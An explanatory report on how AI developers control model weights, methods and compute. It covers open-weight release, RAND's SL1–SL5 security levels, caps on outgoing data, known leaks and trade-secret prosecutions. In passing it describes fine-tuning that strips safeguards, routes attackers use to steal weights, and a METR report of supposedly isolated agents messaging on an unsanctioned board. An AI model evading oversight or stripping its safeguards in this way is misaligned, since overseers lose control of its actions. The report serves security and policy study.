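# Controlling AI Model Weights and Algorithms, and What It Means for the Safety of Open-Weight AI

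## Weights, algorithms and compute, and what it means to control them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build and run one of the most capable models, a developer needs the weights, the algorithms (methods) for producing good weights, and compute, the computing power used in training and running the model. A developer can try to keep each of these to itself. Control here means deciding who may use a model and on what terms, and being able to change that decision later. Some companies guard everything they can. Others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use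 the model only through a service, if at all.

### A file, a body of know-how and a stock of chips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys is contained in the final weights.

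The list is stored as one or more ordinary computer files. When Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, put its size at 2.8 trillion weights and 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. That is about four and a half bits per weight, because developers round the numbers to save space. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does.

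*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The definition excludes weights and raw data. Examples include the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models; the finding that many developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they trained them on; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a finished base model towards answers that people prefer. These insights save compute. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell to about an eighth in two years.

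Training a model takes compute, and so does each use of it, which is called inference. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer use more compute per question. Running a model also requires a minimum amount of hardware. For example, keeping all of Kimi K3 in fast memory takes twenty chips with 80 gigabytes each. Someone who downloads a model therefore still needs hardware to run it, but they can rent that hardware from a cloud provider.

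With hosted access, the developer's machines run the model, and the user never receives the file. The user types into a website or app, or sends requests from a program through an application programming interface (API), and gets back the model's answer.

Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful in different ways. A thief who takes a weight file has a working model at once. A training recipe is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an outsider learning the human-feedback method before its inventors published it. The outsider would not have gained a model, but would have had an advantage in building each later one.

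### How firmly a developer can hold each of them

Weights are the easiest of a developer's secrets to guard, because they form a single object. A company can confine them to a few servers, bar them from laptops and watch for large transfers. RAND has a scale of security levels for how well such measures work against attackers ranging from amateurs to states. Selling access to a model, however, spreads its weights more widely. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that models answer requests on rented processors and in shared data centres in many places, with the same weights used across millions of requests.

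Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. In an invented example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a researcher at an AI company asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher saves it to her laptop. An intruder could now get the recipe by breaking into any one of those employees' accounts. More valuable insights aren't necessarily harder to steal. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Companies increasingly leave such findings unpublished, but the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes their security as probably more neglected than that of weights.

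Compute relies on physical chips, which can be counted as they leave the factory and need buildings and a lot of electricity to run. A government can also stop a shipment of chips at a border, which it cannot do with an idea. But customers can rent chips in another country, and Bengio and colleagues note that newer techniques for spreading training over several data centres have made some projects less dependent on one large site. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on chips. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a rival with a fixed stock of chips can still train a better model each year, though it may fall further behind competitors whose stock is growing.

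### Four ways to lose control

The most obvious way to lose control of weights is theft, including leaks by people with legitimate access. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The weights of Meta's LLaMA did leak in March 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits that leak with starting an ecosystem of derivative models. A thief can take a company's strongest model, including one the company judged too dangerous to offer to anyone.

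Developers sometimes disclose their methods deliberately. Moonshot AI published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code along with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The company claims that the new architecture gets 2.5 times more intelligence out of each unit of compute, and competitors can now study how it does this. Methods also leave with employees who change jobs, and trade-secret law only partly prevents this because it doesn't cover a worker's general knowledge, skill and experience.

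A customer can imitate a hosted model without breaking in or seeing its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and it usually transfers only part of the original model's capability.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft of the same weights by a rival superpower, because publication also gives terrorists access. That seems right about who would gain access, since a state that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself. Publication can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model, because a skilled reader can infer part of its design from the weights.

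### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published that August and which had more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published corrected weights, but it could not have made anyone delete the old ones. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down. This deters casual users, as Bengio and colleagues observe, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has kept.

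Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but nobody can close it again afterwards. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore keeps both options by waiting. However, waiting keeps the model from people who would have used it, and it achieves less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

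Release also ends most of the developer's day-to-day controls.

| Control | With hosted access | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | Filters run on the developer's own machines | Whoever runs the file can leave the filters out |
| Monitoring | The developer can search its logs for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Checking customers and closing accounts | The developer can ask for identification and cut off an abuser | There are no accounts |
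| Patching | One change reaches every user | Each holder chooses whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or restore an older one | Existing copies keep working |

Developers have incomplete control over hosted models and some influence over downloaded ones. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, which can weaken its refusals. A downloaded model keeps what its developer trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove that tendency. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make them harder to remove.

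The developer also keeps its licence, though this may not prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Hardware is probably a stronger constraint. Running and retraining the largest models takes money and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that a single capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

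### Degrees of openness

AI models fall on a scale from closed to open. Bengio and colleagues place models that outsiders cannot use, such as Google's Flamingo, at the closed end. Next come models that people can reach only through an app, then models that accept requests from other companies' software, then models that customers can fine-tune on the developer's machines. In all of these cases, the developer keeps the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical line where the weights become public, because the developer can no longer intervene after that.

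Open-weight releases differ in what else the developer publishes. Many developers publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private. Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive. The BigScience project published the weights, data and code for its model BLOOM, with some limits on use. A fully open release has no such limits. Only these fuller releases come close to what programmers mean by "open source", since nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. The data and training code matter less for misuse, because the weights are enough to run a model and to retrain it. A release that offers little scientific openness can therefore still carry nearly all of the risk.

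### Misuse, concentration and marginal risk

One worry about open models is that people will use them to do harm without anyone seeing it. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. For the most capable language models, the main fears are help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The opposing worry is that if nobody releases weights, a few firms or states will control a capability everyone else depends on. Any rule that keeps weights from a terrorist also keeps them from a hospital that wants to run a model without sending patient records to another company's servers, and from safety researchers who need to look inside the model.

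People on both sides of the argument judge a particular release by its marginal risk, which is the risk if the release happens minus the risk if it does not. A model's capabilities alone do not determine this, because other models, search engines and textbooks may already offer the same help.

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that it came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well, so on that test the release added little to what was already available. OpenAI's evaluators still concluded that publication could contribute some new biological capability.

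The answer depends heavily on the baseline, and a baseline made of earlier releases rises with every new one. Suppose that ten models are released in turn, and each raises the expected harm by 5 percent over the one before. After the tenth, the expected harm is 63 percent higher than at the start. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, and a developer that compares its model only with the last one published will not notice it.

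## Protecting a weight file from theft: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

A developer that decides not to publish a model still has to protect it from theft. Most discussion of how to do that uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff from AI companies. The scale matches five classes of attacker with five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. It covers only the theft of weights, but RAND has since written levels for algorithmic insights.

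RAND started with weights partly because they are valuable and partly because a company can realistically protect them. Few people need to read the file itself, since researchers can query a model, and even train it further, through a program that doesn't reveal the weights.

### Attackers and their methods

The weakest attackers on the scale are amateurs, such as hobbyists and people who use the same attack on thousands of targets at once. Professional hackers come next. They put moderate effort into a target and move on if that fails. The middle category includes criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled employees. RAND groups them because defending against any of them takes about the same investment.

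The two highest classes of attacker consist mostly of states. The lower of the two covers the standard operations of capable intelligence agencies, which the leading countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year. The higher covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of anything public.

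RAND lists 38 methods these attackers might use, in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on the company's machines, steal an employee's credentials, break the system that checks credentials, or bypass it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the file on a less secure server. Some methods, including distillation, are specific to AI. Attackers can also eavesdrop on isolated networks, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe or blackmail staff.

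The experts rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them. Other methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it plugs into.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because each can be a separate route to the file. The ratings for states are less certain than the rest, because experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed widely about what states can do. Several experts with a national security background told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

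### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, login with a second factor, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, a search for stray copies, break-in tests by outsiders |
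| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by states | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network or tamperproof devices, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

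SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and the experts agreed on them. At SL3 a company has to stop trusting its own staff, since any employee might be a spy or have a compromised laptop. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out. At most 50 should be able to work with the weights directly, in a sealed room, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Some experts wanted far fewer, and others thought such cuts in access unnecessary or impractical. Many popular research tools would have to change because they give the user full access to the weights.

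At SL4, the company can no longer rely on general-purpose hardware or software at the most critical points. It stores the weights on machines with their microphones, cameras and wireless parts removed, and nobody may bring a phone near them. The chips use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in 2024. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions.

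The levels also differ in how many independent layers of defence they require. RAND calls a layer independent if it should still hold after every other layer has failed. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could achieve SL5. Some of the required equipment did not exist, including a device that would hold the weights permanently and allow only queries and limited further training.

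### A standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to close that gap. Its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it.

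The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many high-security organisations already follow. It takes 43 controls from 10 families and states what each should mean for an AI company. Eleven controls cover networks and communications, nine cover the supply chain, five cover buying and developing equipment, and five cover the integrity of software and data. Another four cover access, three cover buildings, and three cover staff. Configuration, device authentication and the insider-threat programme have one each.

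These are only the measures that take years to prepare. A full standard would also include most of what governments already require for sensitive systems, but a company could adopt much of that later.

The design is a network with no outside connection, containing even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. The company trains, runs and examines the model in an enclave, where the machines accept only code that staff have tested and signed. Experiments that do not need the weights can run in the wider network under looser rules. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network cable may join two enclaves directly. To move more data than the enclave's limit allows, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive.

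That rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that the sites could train separately and exchange updates on physical drives once a day. They have not settled whether an encrypted long-distance link could be safe enough to avoid the problem.

#### Why the preparation takes years

A building's walls, floors and ceilings must form an unbroken barrier, with soundproofing and usually no windows. Computers also give off faint radio signals that reveal what they are processing, so the rooms need shielding and separate power conditioning. Racks that process the protected models need a further enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The enclosure also guards against a model that might send a message out by varying its chip's emissions. A company cannot easily add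 all this to an existing ordinary data centre.

Chips take even longer to change. SL5 requires AI chips that store their own secret keys, block the host computer from reading their memory, and reject unsigned code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this, and the company's security claims for its commercial products exclude physical attacks. Chipmakers have to include these features before finalising a design, so an AI company has to ask for them years before buying the chips.

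The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The company rechecks their backgrounds every 13 months. But a private company cannot investigate people the way a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any company could reach SL5 without government help. They also do not know how much a building's certification is worth when it comes from the company's own security chief.

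Government clearance might not suit the industry either. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that clearance was too slow and that many technical staff at leading companies were not US citizens. She also thought that extreme secrecy between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that few researchers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

The target date could be too late. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The draft also suits models kept for internal use much better than models a company sells. The public can't reach any part of the protected network, so a company that offers the same model to customers needs another copy outside it. In her talk, Thiergart asked whether serving a model would be possible at SL5 at all.

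### Limiting outgoing data

The size of a weight file helps the defender, because a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second.

Eleven days may be long enough to catch a careless criminal, but it is a poor defence against a state, since RAND found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. RAND suggests much stricter limits than 1 megabyte per second. At SL3, one option is to let researchers run any code on the weights as long as the total output stays below 1 percent of the file's size each year. At SL4, all continuous connections together may carry about 5 percent of the file's size a year, and hardware, such as a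 cable that cannot carry more, has to enforce the limit. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including drives and paper.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1,000 GB) | Four bits per weight (500 GB) | A tenth of the file (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 28 hours |
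| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the whole file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1 percent of the whole file a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Rounding each weight to four bits usually leaves a model working well. Many large models also use only some of their parts for any one answer, so even a quarter of the weights might provide a dangerous capability. RAND therefore advises companies to set the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size.

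For a file this small, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit. SL5 is stricter in practice because several people have to approve any data that leaves, and data should leave rarely. RAND's figures for SL3 do not fit together well either. As an example, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, for up to 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is 60 percent of a one-terabyte model instead of 1 percent. The principle seems sound, but nobody has yet worked out the right numbers, and Thiergart and colleagues also leave the thresholds open.

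A hardware-enforced cap works even if nobody notices the intruder. It stops both a remote hacker and an employee running a script from copying the file quickly. It doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, or protect a second copy on a server outside the cap. An intruder can also use the model where it is. Algorithmic insights get through easily because, as Thiergart points out, they may be only a few lines of code. So do the model's answers, which are enough to distill the model.

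The method also depends on the file being much larger than the data that must legitimately leave. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 percent a year is about 1.6 kilobytes per second. That allows roughly 400 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and a popular chatbot produces far more. The company could divide the work among many sites and give each a separate allowance, but a thief with access to several sites could then take a different piece of the file from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly disruptive to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different settings, since a model that serves a few hundred researchers needs to send out much less data than one that serves the public.

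Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting the bandwidth of outgoing data and requiring two people to approve some actions, measures it described as protection against non-state attackers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, Anthropic enforces its bandwidth limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires a limit enforced in hardware. An intruder who takes over the network's controls might be able to raise the first kind of limit, but cannot raise one set by the physical capacity of a cable. The essay adds that OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

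### Where companies stand now

No company publishes enough for an outsider to confirm its security level, so the available ratings are informed guesses. Anthropic, for example, blacked out passages of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly as a reasonable precaution against showing attackers how its current protections work.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and some were much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. If both are right, the industry moved up about one level in a year and should be able to stop criminals and insiders but not states.

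*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that weights are never safer than the cloud company that stores them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, and the post argues that these must include spies at its own cloud providers, who have physical access to the machines. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied to the post. The disagreement shows how much a security rating depends on who counts as an insider.

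Recent mistakes also make the higher ratings harder to believe. In March 2026, Anthropic revealed information about its model Mythos Preview too early because of an error in its website system, and accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Neither mistake involved weights, but SL3 depends on people following hundreds of small rules every day, so lapses elsewhere in the company are some evidence about how well it protects the weight file.

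The companies' plans differ as well. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review of those plans, rated OpenAI's at about SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, with SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The review found no details that would make these plans credible. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic includes SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations, one level above where the company itself seems to be.

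These ratings matter more than they did in 2024. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 essay, reports that four leading developers had begun to acknowledge that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Before that, they could argue that a model was safe because it lacked the ability. Now their argument depends on filters that block dangerous answers and on keeping the weights away from people who would run the model without the filters.

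### Known losses

Model weights can leak from any organisation that has a copy, not just the developer. Two leaks of strong models are publicly known, and neither required breaking into the developer's servers. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND counts LLaMA as a definite case of a leading model leaking permanently and the Mistral model as an arguable one.

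Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025. A serious incident since then involved unauthorised access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The access lasted several weeks, but nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic ended the access on the day it found out.

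The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. AI agents inside a laboratory are now an insider risk too. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

### Legal duties to secure weights

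California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company can comply with modest protections if it describes them honestly. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of a model counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a national framework in which the theft alone would count.

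The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. They must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. This is close to RAND's SL3. If someone takes the weights in a serious breach, the company has five days to make a first report.

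The code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption reflects marginal risk, since a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one. Each strong open-weight release therefore reduces the number of closed models that a signatory has to protect.

### Can anyone keep the file from a determined state?

RAND's experts disagreed too widely for anyone to be confident that SL5 will stop the strongest attackers. Some believed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought that even SL3 would be enough against everyone. A sceptic could argue that the weights of a working model are harder to protect than a file that is locked away and never used, because the company has to load them onto many machines and engineers have to maintain those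 machines. US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches, and most AI companies are younger and less practised at security.

The usual reply is that a defence can be worthwhile without being perfect. Thiergart was sure that companies could make attacks much more expensive, though she did not promise that SL5 would stop every one. Even the most capable states carry out only a few operations of the highest class, and each one risks exposing a secret method they could use elsewhere. Models also go out of date, so if a theft takes two years and the developer releases a better model every few months, the thief gets one that is no longer close to the frontier.

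The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. RAND points out that states build their tools and networks once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than an outsider would estimate. Attacks are also becoming cheaper for everyone else. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks and found that the AI of April 2026 made such skills far more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. An earlier RAND study had found that AI gave people no statistically significant help on such tasks. RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024, and a criminal group with good AI agents may now be able to do what experts then expected only from states. A company that stays at SL3 is therefore probably less safe each year.

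Whether delay is enough depends on what the company is trying to protect. If it wants to stay ahead of a competitor, a two-year delay may be almost as useful as complete secrecy. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, an old copy is still dangerous, and the delay helps only if people use the time to prepare vaccines, screening or other defences. In either case, the delay ends when another developer publishes an equally capable model. If open-weight models are a few months behind, a company that spends years making its weights impossible to steal may gain only those few months.

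Thiergart replied to this last point that sabotage is also a danger. If two countries were nearly level in a race to automate AI research, each would have a strong reason to sabotage the other's models, and a well-timed attack might put the victim permanently behind. The same isolated networks and vetted staff would protect against sabotage, even if a stolen weight file had become almost worthless.

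## Keeping methods secret: trade-secret law and the prosecution of Linwei Ding

Limiting outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a training method, because an employee could remember it, so developers depend more on the law to protect their methods. A company can sue someone who takes its trade secrets, and the US government can send that person to prison. The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied documents about Google's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China.

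### What the law protects and what it leaves free

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that the weights of frontier models and the methods behind them comfortably meet this test. A company does not have to register a trade secret, and the protection lasts until the information becomes generally known. Because the measures only have to be reasonable, a company with confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who can open a document may win in court even if its security is far below SL5.

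The owner also has to show that somebody took, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully, for example through theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality. Prosecutors can bring two charges. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

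Trade-secret law allows a competitor to work out the same method independently, or to buy a product and take it apart to see how it works, which is called reverse engineering. Lawyers disagree about whether the law also allows a competitor to train a model on the answers of a hosted model.

Employees may also take their general skill to a new job. An engineer who has spent three years training language models knows which ideas tend to fail, and a court would struggle to separate that knowledge from the employer's secrets. Federal law does not let a court bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. California, where many AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

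### The case against Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade Secrets*, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's leak-detection software missed them.

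The uploads went on for about a year. Within weeks of the first one, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later spent almost five months in China helping it raise money. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned the company's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

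Google discovered the theft only after Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with Chinese companies* (2024). Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, which made it look as if he was at work when he was in China. Google then searched his network history and found the uploads, the earliest of which was 19 months old. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

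At a hearing after the trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. The trade secrets among them covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These secrets were mostly about compute. They did not explain how to make a better model, and anyone using them would still have needed a great deal of hardware.

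Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the US Department of Justice called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

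That part of the verdict lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, but prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended at the time of the theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria doubted they had done so, because Ding had finished uploading the files by the spring of 2023 and the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that he had downloaded the same files to his own laptop in December, as part of one continuing crime. Chhabria said they had never made that argument to the jury.

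On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

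On 1 September, a US court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October, the US government sanctioned the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, three of its investment vehicles, and Zhisuan, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

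The case is mixed evidence about how well the law deters theft. Prosecutors won convictions, and the sanctions reach investors whom a US court could not easily try. But Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and Google still missed it for a year and a half. A more careful thief would not have pitched to investors in public. Although the FBI seized Ding's devices, nobody can prove that no other copy of the files exists.

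### xAI's suits over a departing engineer

Elon Musk's company xAI has used trade-secret law in civil court. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of taking secrets about its chatbot Grok. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) sets out the accusations. Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares and quit three days later to join OpenAI. According to xAI, he then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it.

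A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li within a week. The FBI has also investigated him. Prosecutors can use any answers he gives xAI, but if he stays silent, xAI can ask the civil court to hold that against him. Li denies wrongdoing, and the suit was still open in June 2026.

xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, over eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June and did not allow another. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, summarises her reasoning. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, so the question alone does not show that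 OpenAI was pushing Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

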